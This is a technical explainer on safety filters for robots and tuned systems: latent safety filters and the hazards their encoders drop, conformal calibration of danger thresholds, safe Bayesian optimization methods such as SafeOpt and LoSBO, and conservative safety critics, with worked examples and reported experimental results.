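A latent safety filter computes its verdict from only the latent and the proposed action, so two scenes with the same latent get the same verdict on the same action. For example, a monitor that reads only speed can't distinguish a dry floor from a wet one. If the action is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other, the verdict is wrong for one of them, and a better classifier cannot fix this. Some filters also become more conservative when the world model is uncertain or its predictions prove wrong, as in Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, and Cao and Bansal (2026), *When World Models Lie*. These filters can still miss a hazard that the latent omits, because the world model can predict that latent perfectly.

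A hazard can be missing from the latent because the camera doesn't show it, like the rice in an opaque bottle, or because the encoder drops it. Adding a second encoder that reads the same images can help only if the first one dropped the hazard.

Encoders drop safety-relevant information because their training seldom rewards them for keeping it. Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that their encoder reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the walls of one game but lost road tiles in the racing game. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies encoders that learn by predicting the next latent. Suppose a system has two independent quantities, one that shrinks toward zero and one that grows without limit. An encoder that keeps only the shrinking quantity can predict its own next latent perfectly, so the prediction error does not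 push it to keep the growing one. Such training usually includes a term that stops the encoder from giving every image the same latent, but the latents can satisfy that term without varying with the growing quantity.

Toso and colleagues also train the model to reconstruct the robot's actions from the latents before and after them. They prove that, for linear systems, exact reconstruction preserves everything the actions can change within the chosen number of steps. This guarantee does not cover an obstacle that the robot cannot move. The obstacle may also be irrelevant to the task the robot is rewarded for, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that this is not evidence that it is irrelevant to safety.

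### When the camera cannot show the danger

In Kim and colleagues' wax experiment, the camera-only filter usually left the pan on the hotplate, and an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning of this. A simple classifier that read the camera encoder's output correctly labelled 87.0% of held-out images as safe or overheated. But most images were safe, and the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe images was only 62.6%. Kim and colleagues estimated that a colour image removed about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for an infrared image.

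They then trained another world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. The filter built on it lifted the pan in all 20 trials without using an infrared camera. The colour images still contained little information about the current temperature, and the estimate for the new encoder was no higher than before, at 15%. But the model did get better at predicting what lifting the pan would do. The filter therefore lifted the pan reliably but timed the lift poorly. On a brightness scale where 0.75 counts as overheated, it stepped in at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A filter that also received infrared images during operation stepped in at 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

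In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle started on a hot region and had to leave before it overheated, but the colour images showed the damage only after it had left. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the hot region, where no image showed a failure. With infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle off in time.

### Counting the safe cases that share a cell with an unsafe one

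In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues measured how far safety can drop between two states that share a latent. This calculation requires the true state of the system, but a robot's logs often contain only images, actions and outcomes. The measure also cannot rank encoders when the labels are just "safe" and "unsafe", because a single pair of one safe and one unsafe state with the same latent gives the worst possible value. The later study by Mootz, Amani and Akhavian counts logged transitions instead. A transition is one action and the scene in which it began, and a hazard is a transition with an unsafe outcome.

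Two logged transitions almost never have exactly the same latent, so similar latents are grouped before counting, as are similar actions. Transitions with the same latent group and action group form a cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

Suppose the data contain 100 safe transitions and 10 hazards in three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
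|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain hazards and together hold 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 50%. Any filter that gives one verdict per cell and permits no hazard in the data must block cell B, which contains one hazard, and cell C, which contains the other nine. It therefore blocks at least 50% of the safe transitions, and exactly 50% if it permits cell A.

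The general proof takes the same steps. If cell *j* contains *a<sub>j</sub>* safe transitions and *b<sub>j</sub>* hazards, a filter without false permits has to block every cell where *b<sub>j</sub>* is at least 1. It therefore blocks at least

(sum of *a<sub>j</sub>* over the cells with *b<sub>j</sub>* ≥ 1) / (sum of *a<sub>j</sub>* over all cells)

of the safe transitions, which is the overlap.

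The bound applies only to filters with no false permits in the data, and allowing even a few can change the result a lot. A filter that also permits cell B lets through 1 hazard in 10 but blocks only 20% of the safe transitions. The overlap also depends on cell size. It would be 100% if all transitions shared one cell and zero if each had its own. The overlap is therefore useful mainly for comparing latents divided into equally fine cells.

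### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

A filter used on a robot does not have to give one verdict per cell. Mootz and colleagues train a classifier that reads the latent and the action directly and gives each action a danger score. They then set the threshold by conformal calibration, which works as follows:

1. Train the encoder and the classifier, and change neither afterwards.
2. Collect *n* hazards that played no part in the training, and compute their scores.
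3. Choose a tolerated false-permit rate δ, and round δ × (*n* + 1) down to a whole number *k*.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the *k*-th as the threshold. Permit an action if its score is below the threshold, and block it otherwise.

In the maze experiment, *n* was 598 and δ was 2%. This made *k* 11 (0.02 × 599 = 11.98, rounded down), so the threshold was the 11th smallest of the 598 hazard scores.

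The guarantee follows from counting. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the 598 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter permits the hazard only if its score is among the 11 lowest, which has a probability of 11/599, or 1.8%. A 2% level requires at least 49 held-out hazards, because with fewer, *k* would be zero.

This argument doesn't require a good score. If the scores were random numbers, the threshold would still keep the false-permit rate below 2%, but the filter would also permit only about 2% of safe actions. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) also explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee always holds, but usefulness depends mainly on the score.

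The 2% is an average over possible sets of calibration hazards as well as over new hazards. An unlucky set produces a threshold that is too high, and the filter permits more than 2% of new hazards for as long as it uses that threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for this variation. For 598 calibration hazards and *k* = 11, it gives a true false-permit rate between about 1.0% and 2.8% for nine out of ten calibration sets.

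The 2% is also an average over all kinds of hazard. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a method that meets a 90% guarantee by always being right about a group that makes up 90% of the population and always being wrong about everyone else. Similarly, a filter could catch every collision with a wall, miss every collision with a box, and stay within its limit as long as boxes cause few of the collisions.

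If someone knows the kinds of hazard in advance, calibrating separately on each kind gives a guarantee for each, as *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) explains. A guarantee for every individual case is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration for the robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle. They recorded 50 spills and chose a level of 12%, so the threshold was the sixth-lowest spill probability that the model had predicted for those spills. The threshold was 0.02 for the model that used only the camera and 0.24 for a model with a touch sensor, which helps tell a full bottle from an empty one.

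With these thresholds, both filters let the arm spill rice in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle, close to the chosen level. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed it in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. Calibration corrected the camera-only model's underestimate of spill risk, but its filter then blocked most harmless movements because the model still could not distinguish the two bottles.

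### Three latents for the same maze

Mootz and colleagues tested their measure in a simulated U-shaped maze through which a planner pushes a ball to a goal. Each episode adds one square of wall at a random place as an obstacle. The encoders receive two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. Only the images show the obstacle. Each action consists of five pushes. If the filter blocks an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as a hazard if the ball hits a wall or the obstacle during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8% of the transitions were hazards.

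The study compares three existing designs that use safety labels differently in training. The planner latent comes from the world model of Toso and colleagues, which is trained without safety labels, and the filter's classifier is added afterwards. The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of world model, but one that is also trained to predict safety labels. The safety latent comes from a separate encoder that is trained only on safety labels and runs alongside the unchanged world model. The first two latents have 192 numbers each, and the safety latent has 20.

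| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions blocked at the 2% level | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards permitted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the obstacle permitted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

All three filters permitted about 2% of all hazards, as they were calibrated to do. At that rate, the filter that used the safety latent blocked about half as many safe actions as the others.

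The filter on the planner latent met the overall limit, permitting 1.8% of hazards, but it permitted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the obstacle, more than seven times the limit. The overall rate was low because most hazards in the data are collisions with the maze's fixed walls, which a filter can learn to predict from the ball's position and velocity. Anyone who checked only the overall rate would conclude that the filter worked as intended.

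One remedy would be to calibrate a second threshold on obstacle hazards alone and use the lower of the two. On the planner latent, the filter would then block more than 30.2% of safe actions, because it cannot locate the obstacle and would have to apply the lower threshold everywhere in the maze.

The overlap figures come from dividing the latents into 100 groups and the actions into 9, which makes 900 cells for 96,000 transitions. An average cell holds about 107 transitions, of which 18 are hazards. If the cells had nothing to do with safety, nearly every cell would contain a hazard and the overlap would be close to 1. The planner latent's overlap is almost that high, although its filter is far from useless. With 50 groups of latents, the overlap was 0.97 to 1.00 for the planner latent and 0.52 to 0.54 for the safety latent. With 200 groups, it was 0.84 to 0.86 for the planner latent and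 0.37 for the safety latent. The safety latent came out best each time, but the order of the other two depended on the cell size. The overlap is therefore more reliable for telling a good latent from a poor one than for ranking two poor ones.

The information in a latent only partly explains how many safe actions its filter blocks. Mootz and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the full simulation state, including the obstacle's position. At the 2% level, it blocked 25.9% of safe actions, more than the classifier on the safety latent, even though the full state omits nothing. A classifier given only the ball's position and velocity blocked 55.6%, while the classifier on the planner latent, which also lacks the obstacle, blocked 30.2%. The same information is apparently easier to learn from in some forms than in others. The safety latent's advantage also depends on how strict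 the filter is. At the 0.2% level, its filter blocked 28.0% of safe actions and the planner latent's filter blocked 66.8%, while at the 20% level all three filters blocked about 4%.

### 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the obstacle

To test whether each latent retains the obstacle's position, Mootz and colleagues built pairs of scenes with the same ball position, velocity and action. Only the obstacle's position differs, which makes the action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. They found 1,794 such pairs near the obstacle and drew 600 at random.

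In the planner latent, the two scenes of a pair were practically identical. The typical distance between them was about 0.001% of the distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. The filter on this latent treated both scenes the same way in every pair, wrongly blocking the safe scene in 484 pairs and wrongly permitting the hazard in 116. The filter on the safety latent permitted the safe scene and blocked the hazard in 86% of pairs.

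The filter on the jointly trained latent did this in only 10% of pairs, although its encoder was trained partly on safety labels. The experiment does not establish why, but one possible reason is that the ball's position and velocity already predict most of the labels, so the training gained little from keeping the obstacle as well. Mootz and colleagues trained this model only once, with a single weight on the safety labels, and a greater weight might have changed the result. The latent's size does not explain the loss, since a latent of 20 numbers kept the obstacle while one of 192 lost it.

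### The planner with each filter

Finally, Mootz and colleagues ran the planner with each filter in 150 new episodes. An episode ended at the goal, at the first contact, or after 60 actions. The goal was reachable in 109 of the episodes, and the shares of goals reached are calculated from those 109.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped without contact | Episodes ending at a wall | Episodes ending at the obstacle |
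|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the filter on the safety latent, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter and had far fewer contacts. The other two latent filters prevented most contacts largely by stopping the ball, which then never reached the goal. The safety latent's filter let the ball touch a wall in 6% of episodes, more often than the other two did. A ball that keeps moving has more chances to hit something. The differences in contacts with the obstacle amount to only a few episodes, so they are weak evidence.

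The 2% guarantee does not cover this last test, because the calibration hazards that set the threshold came from random actions. The planner chooses actions that bring the ball closer to its goal, so its hazards may look different. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to planned actions and testing on real robots for future work. All their results come from this one simulated maze and one type of world model.

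## Safe parameter tuning with a Gaussian process

The encoders in the maze learned from data which scenes to treat as alike. With a Gaussian process, the designer makes more of that choice by writing a formula for how similar two inputs are. From the formula, one can calculate exactly how far an input can be from a single safe example and still be judged safe, and what a badly chosen formula would let through.

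Engineers use Gaussian processes to tune systems that they can only test by running them. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, give the example of electrodes implanted in patients with spinal cord injuries. Some stimulation patterns help rehabilitation and others cause pain, and doctors learn which is which by trying them. Each trial returns a noisy score, and a setting is safe if its true score is at least a threshold *h*. One trial does not affect the results of later ones, so the monitor does not need to plan ahead as a shield does. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, searches for the best setting but tries only those its model predicts are safe.

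### Kernels, length scales and the permit rule

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For every setting it gives an expected score and a standard deviation, and each trial updates both, mostly for settings similar to the one tried. The kernel defines similarity. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

*k*(*x*, *x′*) = exp(−*r*² / (2*ℓ*²)),

where *r* is the distance between the two settings and *ℓ* is the length scale. Two settings one length scale apart have a similarity of 0.61, and at three length scales it is down to 0.01. Anyone who uses this kernel assumes that scores vary very smoothly, and that they vary about as fast in one part of the range as in another. The length scale says how fast.

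After some trials with scores **y**, the mean and variance at a setting *x* are

*μ*(*x*) = **k**(*x*)ᵀ (**K** + *σ*²**I**)⁻¹ **y**

*s*²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**(*x*)ᵀ (**K** + *σ*²**I**)⁻¹ **k**(*x*).

Here **k**(*x*) lists the similarities between *x* and the tried settings, **K** holds the similarities among the tried settings, *σ*² is the variance of the noise and **I** is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores. With a fixed kernel, the variance depends on which settings were tried but not on their scores, so even a very surprising score does not increase it.

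The monitor permits a setting if its pessimistic estimate reaches the threshold:

*μ*(*x*) − *β* × *s*(*x*) ≥ *h*.

The multiplier *β* sets how pessimistic the estimate is. Far from all trials, the mean and standard deviation return to their starting values, usually 0 and 1, so these values determine the default decision for untested settings. With *β* = 2, the pessimistic estimate there is −2, and a monitor with a threshold of 0 blocks those settings. With a threshold of −3, it would permit every setting before the first trial.

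### How far one safe trial reaches

Suppose there has been one trial, without noise, and it returned a score of 1. The threshold is 0 and *β* is 2. At a distance *r* from the tried setting, the mean is *k* and the variance is 1 − *k*², where *k* is the similarity at that distance. The monitor permits the setting if

*k* ≥ 2 × √(1 − *k*²),

which means *k*² ≥ 0.8. Solving for the distance gives *r* ≤ *ℓ* × √(ln 1.25), or about 0.47 length scales.

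The permitted distance is proportional to the length scale, so a designer who picks a length scale four times too long gets a region four times as wide from the same trial. For a general multiplier, the distance is *ℓ* × √(ln(1 + 1/*β*²)):

| Multiplier *β* | Permitted distance, length scale 1 | Permitted distance, length scale 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
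| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If the true score at distance *r* is the cosine of *r*, settings are safe up to a distance of 1.57. With *β* = 2, the monitor with length scale 4 permits everything up to 1.89, so the settings between 1.57 and 1.89 are false permits. The monitor with length scale 1 makes no false permits but blocks the safe settings between 0.47 and 1.57. One trial is not enough to tell which length scale is better.

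### How SafeOpt widens the permitted region

SafeOpt starts from a seed set containing at least one setting that the user already knows to be safe. In each round, it identifies the permitted settings that might be the best and those that might help expand the permitted region, then tries the one with the most uncertain score. It then updates the model with the new score, which can expand the permitted region.

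In the example, suppose the second trial is at the edge of the region, 0.47 length scales out, and also returns 1. The region then extends to about 1.08 length scales on that side. The second step is longer than the first because two equal scores suggest that the function is flat there.

The original SafeOpt also uses a limit *L* on how fast the score can change. It permits a new setting if some setting that it already permits has a pessimistic estimate of at least *h* plus *L* times the distance between the two. SafeOpt may not have tried that permitted setting, so this rule still relies on the Gaussian process being right about untried settings. Sui and colleagues note that the pessimistic estimate can also be enough on its own to permit a new setting, and some later versions drop the limit on change.

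If the assumptions of Sui and colleagues hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. It may permanently block a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe stretch. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm could certify such a setting as safe from the same assumptions.

### The proven multiplier and the one in the code

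The guarantee depends on *β*, and the proof needs a bound *B* on the norm of the unknown function. The norm is a single number that measures how large a function is and how sharply it bends relative to the kernel's length scale. A function built from kernel bumps with heights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, centred at *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, has a squared norm of

Σ *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), summed over all pairs *i*, *j*.

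A single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. A function with a peak of height 1 and an equally deep dip about two length scales away can have a norm of about 1.6.

The multiplier that Sui and colleagues prove safe is the square root of

2*B*² + 300 × *γ* × ln³(*t*/δ),

where *t* is the number of the trial and *γ* measures how much *t* trials could reveal about the function. With *γ* = 1 and δ = 1%, the multiplier exceeds 300 by the tenth trial. In the example above, that would shrink the permitted distance to about 0.003 length scales. Later proofs brought the multiplier down to *B* plus a term for noise. Without noise it is simply *B*, so *β* = 2 in the example is safe for every function with a norm of at most 2.

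In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the proven multiplier with a guess, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4, which carries no guarantee. To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average score, so that part of the range was unsafe. The table also includes LoSBO, their variant of SafeOpt, which uses a limit on how fast the function can change, instead of the Gaussian process, to determine what is safe.

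| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, *β* = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Proven *β*, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Proven *β*, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Proven *β*, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
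| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Final performance is the chosen setting's margin above the threshold, divided by the largest possible margin. With *β* = 2, about 4% of all runs tried an unsafe setting, but on one function 2,862 of 10,000 runs did. Someone tuning a single machine faces only one function and cannot tell beforehand whether it is one where unsafe trials are common.

The proven multiplier removed the violations as long as the norm bound was correct. With a bound of 2.5 instead of 10, the same formula for *β* no longer carries its guarantee, and 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function tried an unsafe setting. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive the norm bound from what they typically know about a system. For example, an engineer may know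 how quickly a motor's temperature can rise, but not the norm of the function that relates the motor's settings to its temperature.

### Wrong length scale and wrong kernel family

Fiedler and colleagues also tested a length scale four times too long. They used Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel. They gave SafeOpt the proven multiplier, a valid limit on how fast the function could change, and the norm that was correct under the true kernel. At the confidence they chose, at most 1% of runs should have included an unsafe trial.

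*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The two figures cannot describe the same set of runs, because an average over functions cannot exceed the figure for the worst one. The journal version (2024) repeats both without explanation. Each figure is about ten times the rate the guarantee allows.

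A length scale that is too long makes the standard deviation too small between trials, as in the worked example. It can also raise the function's norm, because the same bend is sharper relative to a longer length scale. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel, which Fiedler and colleagues used elsewhere, making the length scale four times longer can raise a function's norm by a factor of up to eight. A norm bound of 10 would then have to increase to 80 to remain valid for every function it used to cover.

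A length scale that is too short mainly makes the monitor block more. Setting it to a fifth of its true value reduces the permitted distance in the worked example from 0.47 to 0.09. When Fiedler and colleagues tested a length scale that was too short, performance dropped further than it did with one that was too long.

In another experiment, the true functions came from a Matérn-3/2 kernel while SafeOpt used a squared-exponential kernel with the same length scale. SafeOpt performed essentially the same as with the correct kernel. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the correct length scale matters more than the correct family. The worked example supports this. The permitted distance is 0.32 length scales with a Matérn-3/2 kernel and 0.47 with a squared-exponential one, so choosing the wrong family widens the region by about half, whereas the wrong length scale made it four times as wide.

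This experiment is weaker evidence about safety than about performance, because Fiedler and colleagues don't report how many of its trials were unsafe. The guarantee also didn't cover these runs. Functions built from Matérn-3/2 bumps have kinks in their curvature (the rate at which the slope changes), and the squared-exponential kernel assigns a finite norm only to functions with no kinks in any derivative, so no norm bound would have been large enough.

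Fitting the length scale to the data during tuning is common in ordinary optimization, but it is an unreliable remedy here because a safe optimizer collects data only where it already permits trials. If the score changes slowly there and drops sharply just outside, the fitted length scale will be too long for the area of the drop. Fiedler and colleagues add that theoretical guarantees for adapting such settings are only slowly emerging.

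### When caution stops exploration

Raising *β* or the norm bound makes false permits rarer, but it can prevent the optimizer from trying anything new. In experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, 30% of runs never started even with the correct norm bound, and 68% never started with a bound twice as high.

SafeOpt chooses from a finite grid of settings. If neighbouring settings in the worked example are 0.1 length scales apart and *β* is 10, the permitted distance of 0.0998 falls just short of the next setting. The optimizer can then only repeat the first trial, which teaches it nothing because the first measurement had no noise. The block is permanent, like the one on the safe step south from tile 4 of the ledge, because the only data that could lift it would come from trying what it blocks.

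Assuming too much noise can have the same effect. In most of their comparisons, Fiedler and colleagues used noise of at most 0.01 but set the Gaussian process's noise variance to 0.01, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.1 at a setting after one trial. With a norm bound of 10, the multiplier on that standard deviation is above 10, so the pessimistic estimate is more than 1 below the measured score, although the measurement is off by at most 0.01. SafeOpt therefore cannot permit a neighbouring setting unless the first score is far above the threshold.

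In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026), engineers at Ericsson describe this problem for mobile antennas, where testing one setting can take a day. They warn that an optimizer with a badly placed seed set and a cautious multiplier may never leave its first region. To avoid this, they add up to ten data points from a similar antenna before tuning starts. They measure similarity on a different parameter. For example, they compare how the two antennas responded to changes in beam width before transferring data about tilt.

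Borrowing data from another antenna can open regions that the optimizer could not have reached from its own seed. In one of Castell Blasco and Bouton's examples, the borrowed data created three separate permitted regions. But the model treats borrowed points as if they came from the new antenna. If two antennas respond alike to beam width but differently to tilt, the monitor may permit a tilt that is safe only on the other antenna. Castell Blasco and Bouton found that the similarity carried over between antennas in their simulations.

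### Basing the verdict on a limit on change

LoSBO takes the verdict away from the Gaussian process. After a trial at *x* with a measured score *y*, it permits another setting *x′* if

*y* − *E* − *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*) ≥ *h*,

where *E* is a bound on the noise and *L* is the limit on how fast the score can change. This is the rule of the learner in the speed example that limited how quickly clearance could fall, with an allowance for noise. The left-hand side is the lowest true score that *x′* could have.

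If *L* and *E* are correct, LoSBO provably never tries an unsafe setting, whatever the kernel, length scale or multiplier. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose which permitted setting to try next, so a poor length scale can make the search slower but not less safe.

LoSBO also explores more easily. In the noise example above, it subtracts 0.02 from the measured score, while SafeOpt subtracts more than 1. This smaller subtraction probably explains why only 0.018% of LoSBO runs failed to start. The noise never exceeded 0.01, but Fiedler and colleagues doubled the allowance so that noise would not push a borderline safe setting's measured score below the threshold and cause a false alarm.

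The zero violations in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated *L* from the true function and added 10%. LoSBO therefore started with a correct limit, and the proof guaranteed its safety. Their experiments do not show what happens when a user guesses *L* too low. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can at least interpret such a limit, and can sometimes derive it from physics or detailed simulations. Estimating it from trials is risky, because the trials would have to be safe before anyone knew the limit. A limit that is too high stops exploration. A single limit for the whole range also has to fit the steepest part, so it can make the monitor overly cautious where the score changes slowly.

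### Adjusting the multiplier after each failure

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop all assumptions about the shape of the function and accept some unsafe trials in return. Users choose a tolerated share α of unsafe trials. D-SAFE-BOCP, their method, raises the multiplier after each unsafe trial and lowers it after each safe one, whereas conformal calibration for the maze filters set one threshold from held-out hazards.

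The method keeps a running score *Δ* of how far it is over its budget. After each trial,

new *Δ* = old *Δ* + *η* × (*e* − *α*′),

where *e* is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, *η* is the step size, and *α*′ is a target slightly below α that allows for the limited number of trials. When *Δ* is 0 or less, *β* is 0 and the monitor permits any setting with an expected score above the threshold. As *Δ* approaches 1, *β* grows without limit. Once *Δ* reaches 1, the monitor permits only the seed set.

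One test used 50 trials, a tolerated share of 30% and a step size of 2. If *Δ* starts at 0, *α*′ is about 0.276. An unsafe first trial raises *Δ* to 1.45, so the next trial has to use the seed set. That trial is safe and lowers *Δ* to 0.90, which gives a multiplier of about 1.6. A second safe trial lowers the multiplier to 0.45, and a third returns it to 0.

Once *Δ* reaches 1, only seed settings are available. Because these are safe, *Δ* can never rise far above 1, which guarantees a limit on the number of unsafe trials for any function and any kernel. The method needs a safe seed set and error-free feedback on whether each trial was safe. A second version handles noisy feedback if the user can bound how often large errors occur.

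Zhang and colleagues tested SafeOpt and their own method, D-SAFE-BOCP, with a kernel whose length scale was three times too long, 2.7 instead of 0.9. Up to 10% of the 20 trials were allowed to be unsafe. SafeOpt exceeded that limit, while D-SAFE-BOCP stayed below it. With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt had no unsafe trials. In another test with the overlong length scale, SafeOpt met its safety requirement only when the feedback was very noisy, because the noise widened its intervals enough to offset the error in the length scale.

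D-SAFE-BOCP suits problems where a failure does little harm, such as recommending a film that the user dislikes. If 30% of trials may be unsafe, 15 out of 50 can fail, which would be unacceptable for spinal stimulation or a robot that can break. A lower limit reduces the number of failures, but a limit below 2% allows none in 50 trials, so the method cannot learn from failures.

### Estimated norms and learned dynamics

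*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the norm bound but estimates it from data, with statistical guarantees, so users don't have to supply a number they do not know. The method still needs assumptions, because a sharp dip between the tried settings would raise the norm without changing any of the measured scores. Other recent work, including *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026), improves the choice of the next trial but still uses a Gaussian process to decide which trials are safe.

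A Gaussian process can also be used inside a shield to predict how a system will move, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026). Engineers supply a simple backup controller and a set of states in which it provably keeps the system safe. Before each action, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the agent took the action and the backup controller then took over. Each prediction is a region that should contain the true state with high probability, and the regions usually grow with each step. The shield permits the action only if every region is safe and the last one lies inside the backup controller's set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

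Goodall and Belardinelli fit the length scales to the data as training proceeds. By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every evaluation on all ten simulated tasks. But safety violations occurred early in training, when the model had little data and its uncertainty estimates were not yet reliable. The paper's theorem assumes that these estimates are well calibrated, so it does not cover this early period.

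On the hardest task, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward, the shield had the opposite problem and blocked the learned policy at every step, leaving the backup controller in charge. The robot never fell and scored 1,000 points, the full reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the shield's usefulness depends heavily on how good the backup controller is and how large a region engineers can verify for it.

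## A safety critic trained to overestimate danger

Unlike a Gaussian process, an ordinary neural network has no starting values to return to far from its data, so its danger estimate for an unfamiliar input may be high or low without the designer having chosen either. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tries to build in caution through a training objective that raises the estimated danger of some actions above what the data show. A short calculation shows which actions these are, and they are not always the unfamiliar ones.

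### Learning the probability of failure

A safety critic is a model, usually a neural network, that estimates how likely an agent is to fail if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its current policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train the critic while the agent is still exploring. The only feedback about safety is whether the agent has failed, and a failure ends the episode.

Many dangerous actions do no immediate harm, so the critic learns partly from its own estimates for later states. If an action causes a failure, the training target for that action is 1. Otherwise, the target is the critic's estimate for the next state and the policy's next action, multiplied by a discount of 0.99. If a robot arm pushes a tall block too hard and the block topples two steps later, repeated training carries the high estimate back from the failure to the push.

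### How the objective shifts each estimate

An ordinary critic minimises only the squared gap between its estimates and their targets. The conservative critic minimises

*α* × (mean estimate for recorded actions − mean estimate for the policy's actions) + ½ × mean squared gap between estimates and targets.

The first part shrinks when the policy's actions look more dangerous and the recorded actions look less dangerous. The weight *α* sets how much this part counts.

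The effect is easy to derive for a critic that stores a separate number for every state and action. In one state, let *π* be the probability that the policy picks a certain action, and *d* that action's share of the recorded actions. The terms that contain its estimate *Q* are

*α* × (*d* − *π*) × *Q* + ½ × *d* × (*Q* − target)².

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to *Q* is zero:

*α* × (*d* − *π*) + *d* × (*Q* − target) = 0.

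Dividing by *d* and rearranging gives

*Q* = target + *α* × (*π*/*d* − 1).

With *α* = 0.05, three actions would shift as follows:

| Action | Policy probability *π* | Data probability *d* | Shift in estimated danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in the policy, rare in the data | 0.5 | 0.05 | +0.45 |
| Rare in both | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Rare in the policy, common in the data | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.045 |

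The shift depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on how many examples support the estimate. The action in the middle row makes up 1% of the records, perhaps a single example, but it gets no extra caution.

The shifts in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, average *α* × Σ (*π* − *d*)²/*d*, which is never negative. The objective therefore overestimates danger on average across the policy's actions, but it can underestimate it for individual actions. Suppose the policy picks each of two actions half the time, but the first makes up 10% of the records and the second 90%. With *α* = 0.05, the first action's estimated danger rises by 0.2 and the second's falls by 0.022. If the second action actually fails 2% of the time, its estimate falls to about zero.

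A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so even its estimate of danger averaged over the actions in a single state may be too low. The failure bound of Bharadhwaj and colleagues relies only on an average over both states and actions.

### Actions and states with no examples

If the data contain a state but not a particular action in that state, *d* is zero and no target holds the action's danger estimate down. Training then pushes the estimate up to the critic's cap of 1, as long as the policy sometimes proposes the action.

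If a state is missing from the data, the training objective has no term for it, so a critic stored as a table keeps its starting value there. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), the critic estimates the probability of staying safe, and every entry in its table starts at 0.5. Until the agent has visited an entry, the verdict depends only on whether 0.5 meets the threshold. The paper also uses a neural critic that raises its output to the power of 4 on one map and 2 on another. If the output is 0.5 before training, the starting estimates are about 0.06 and 0.25, so the exponent also makes the untrained critic more cautious.

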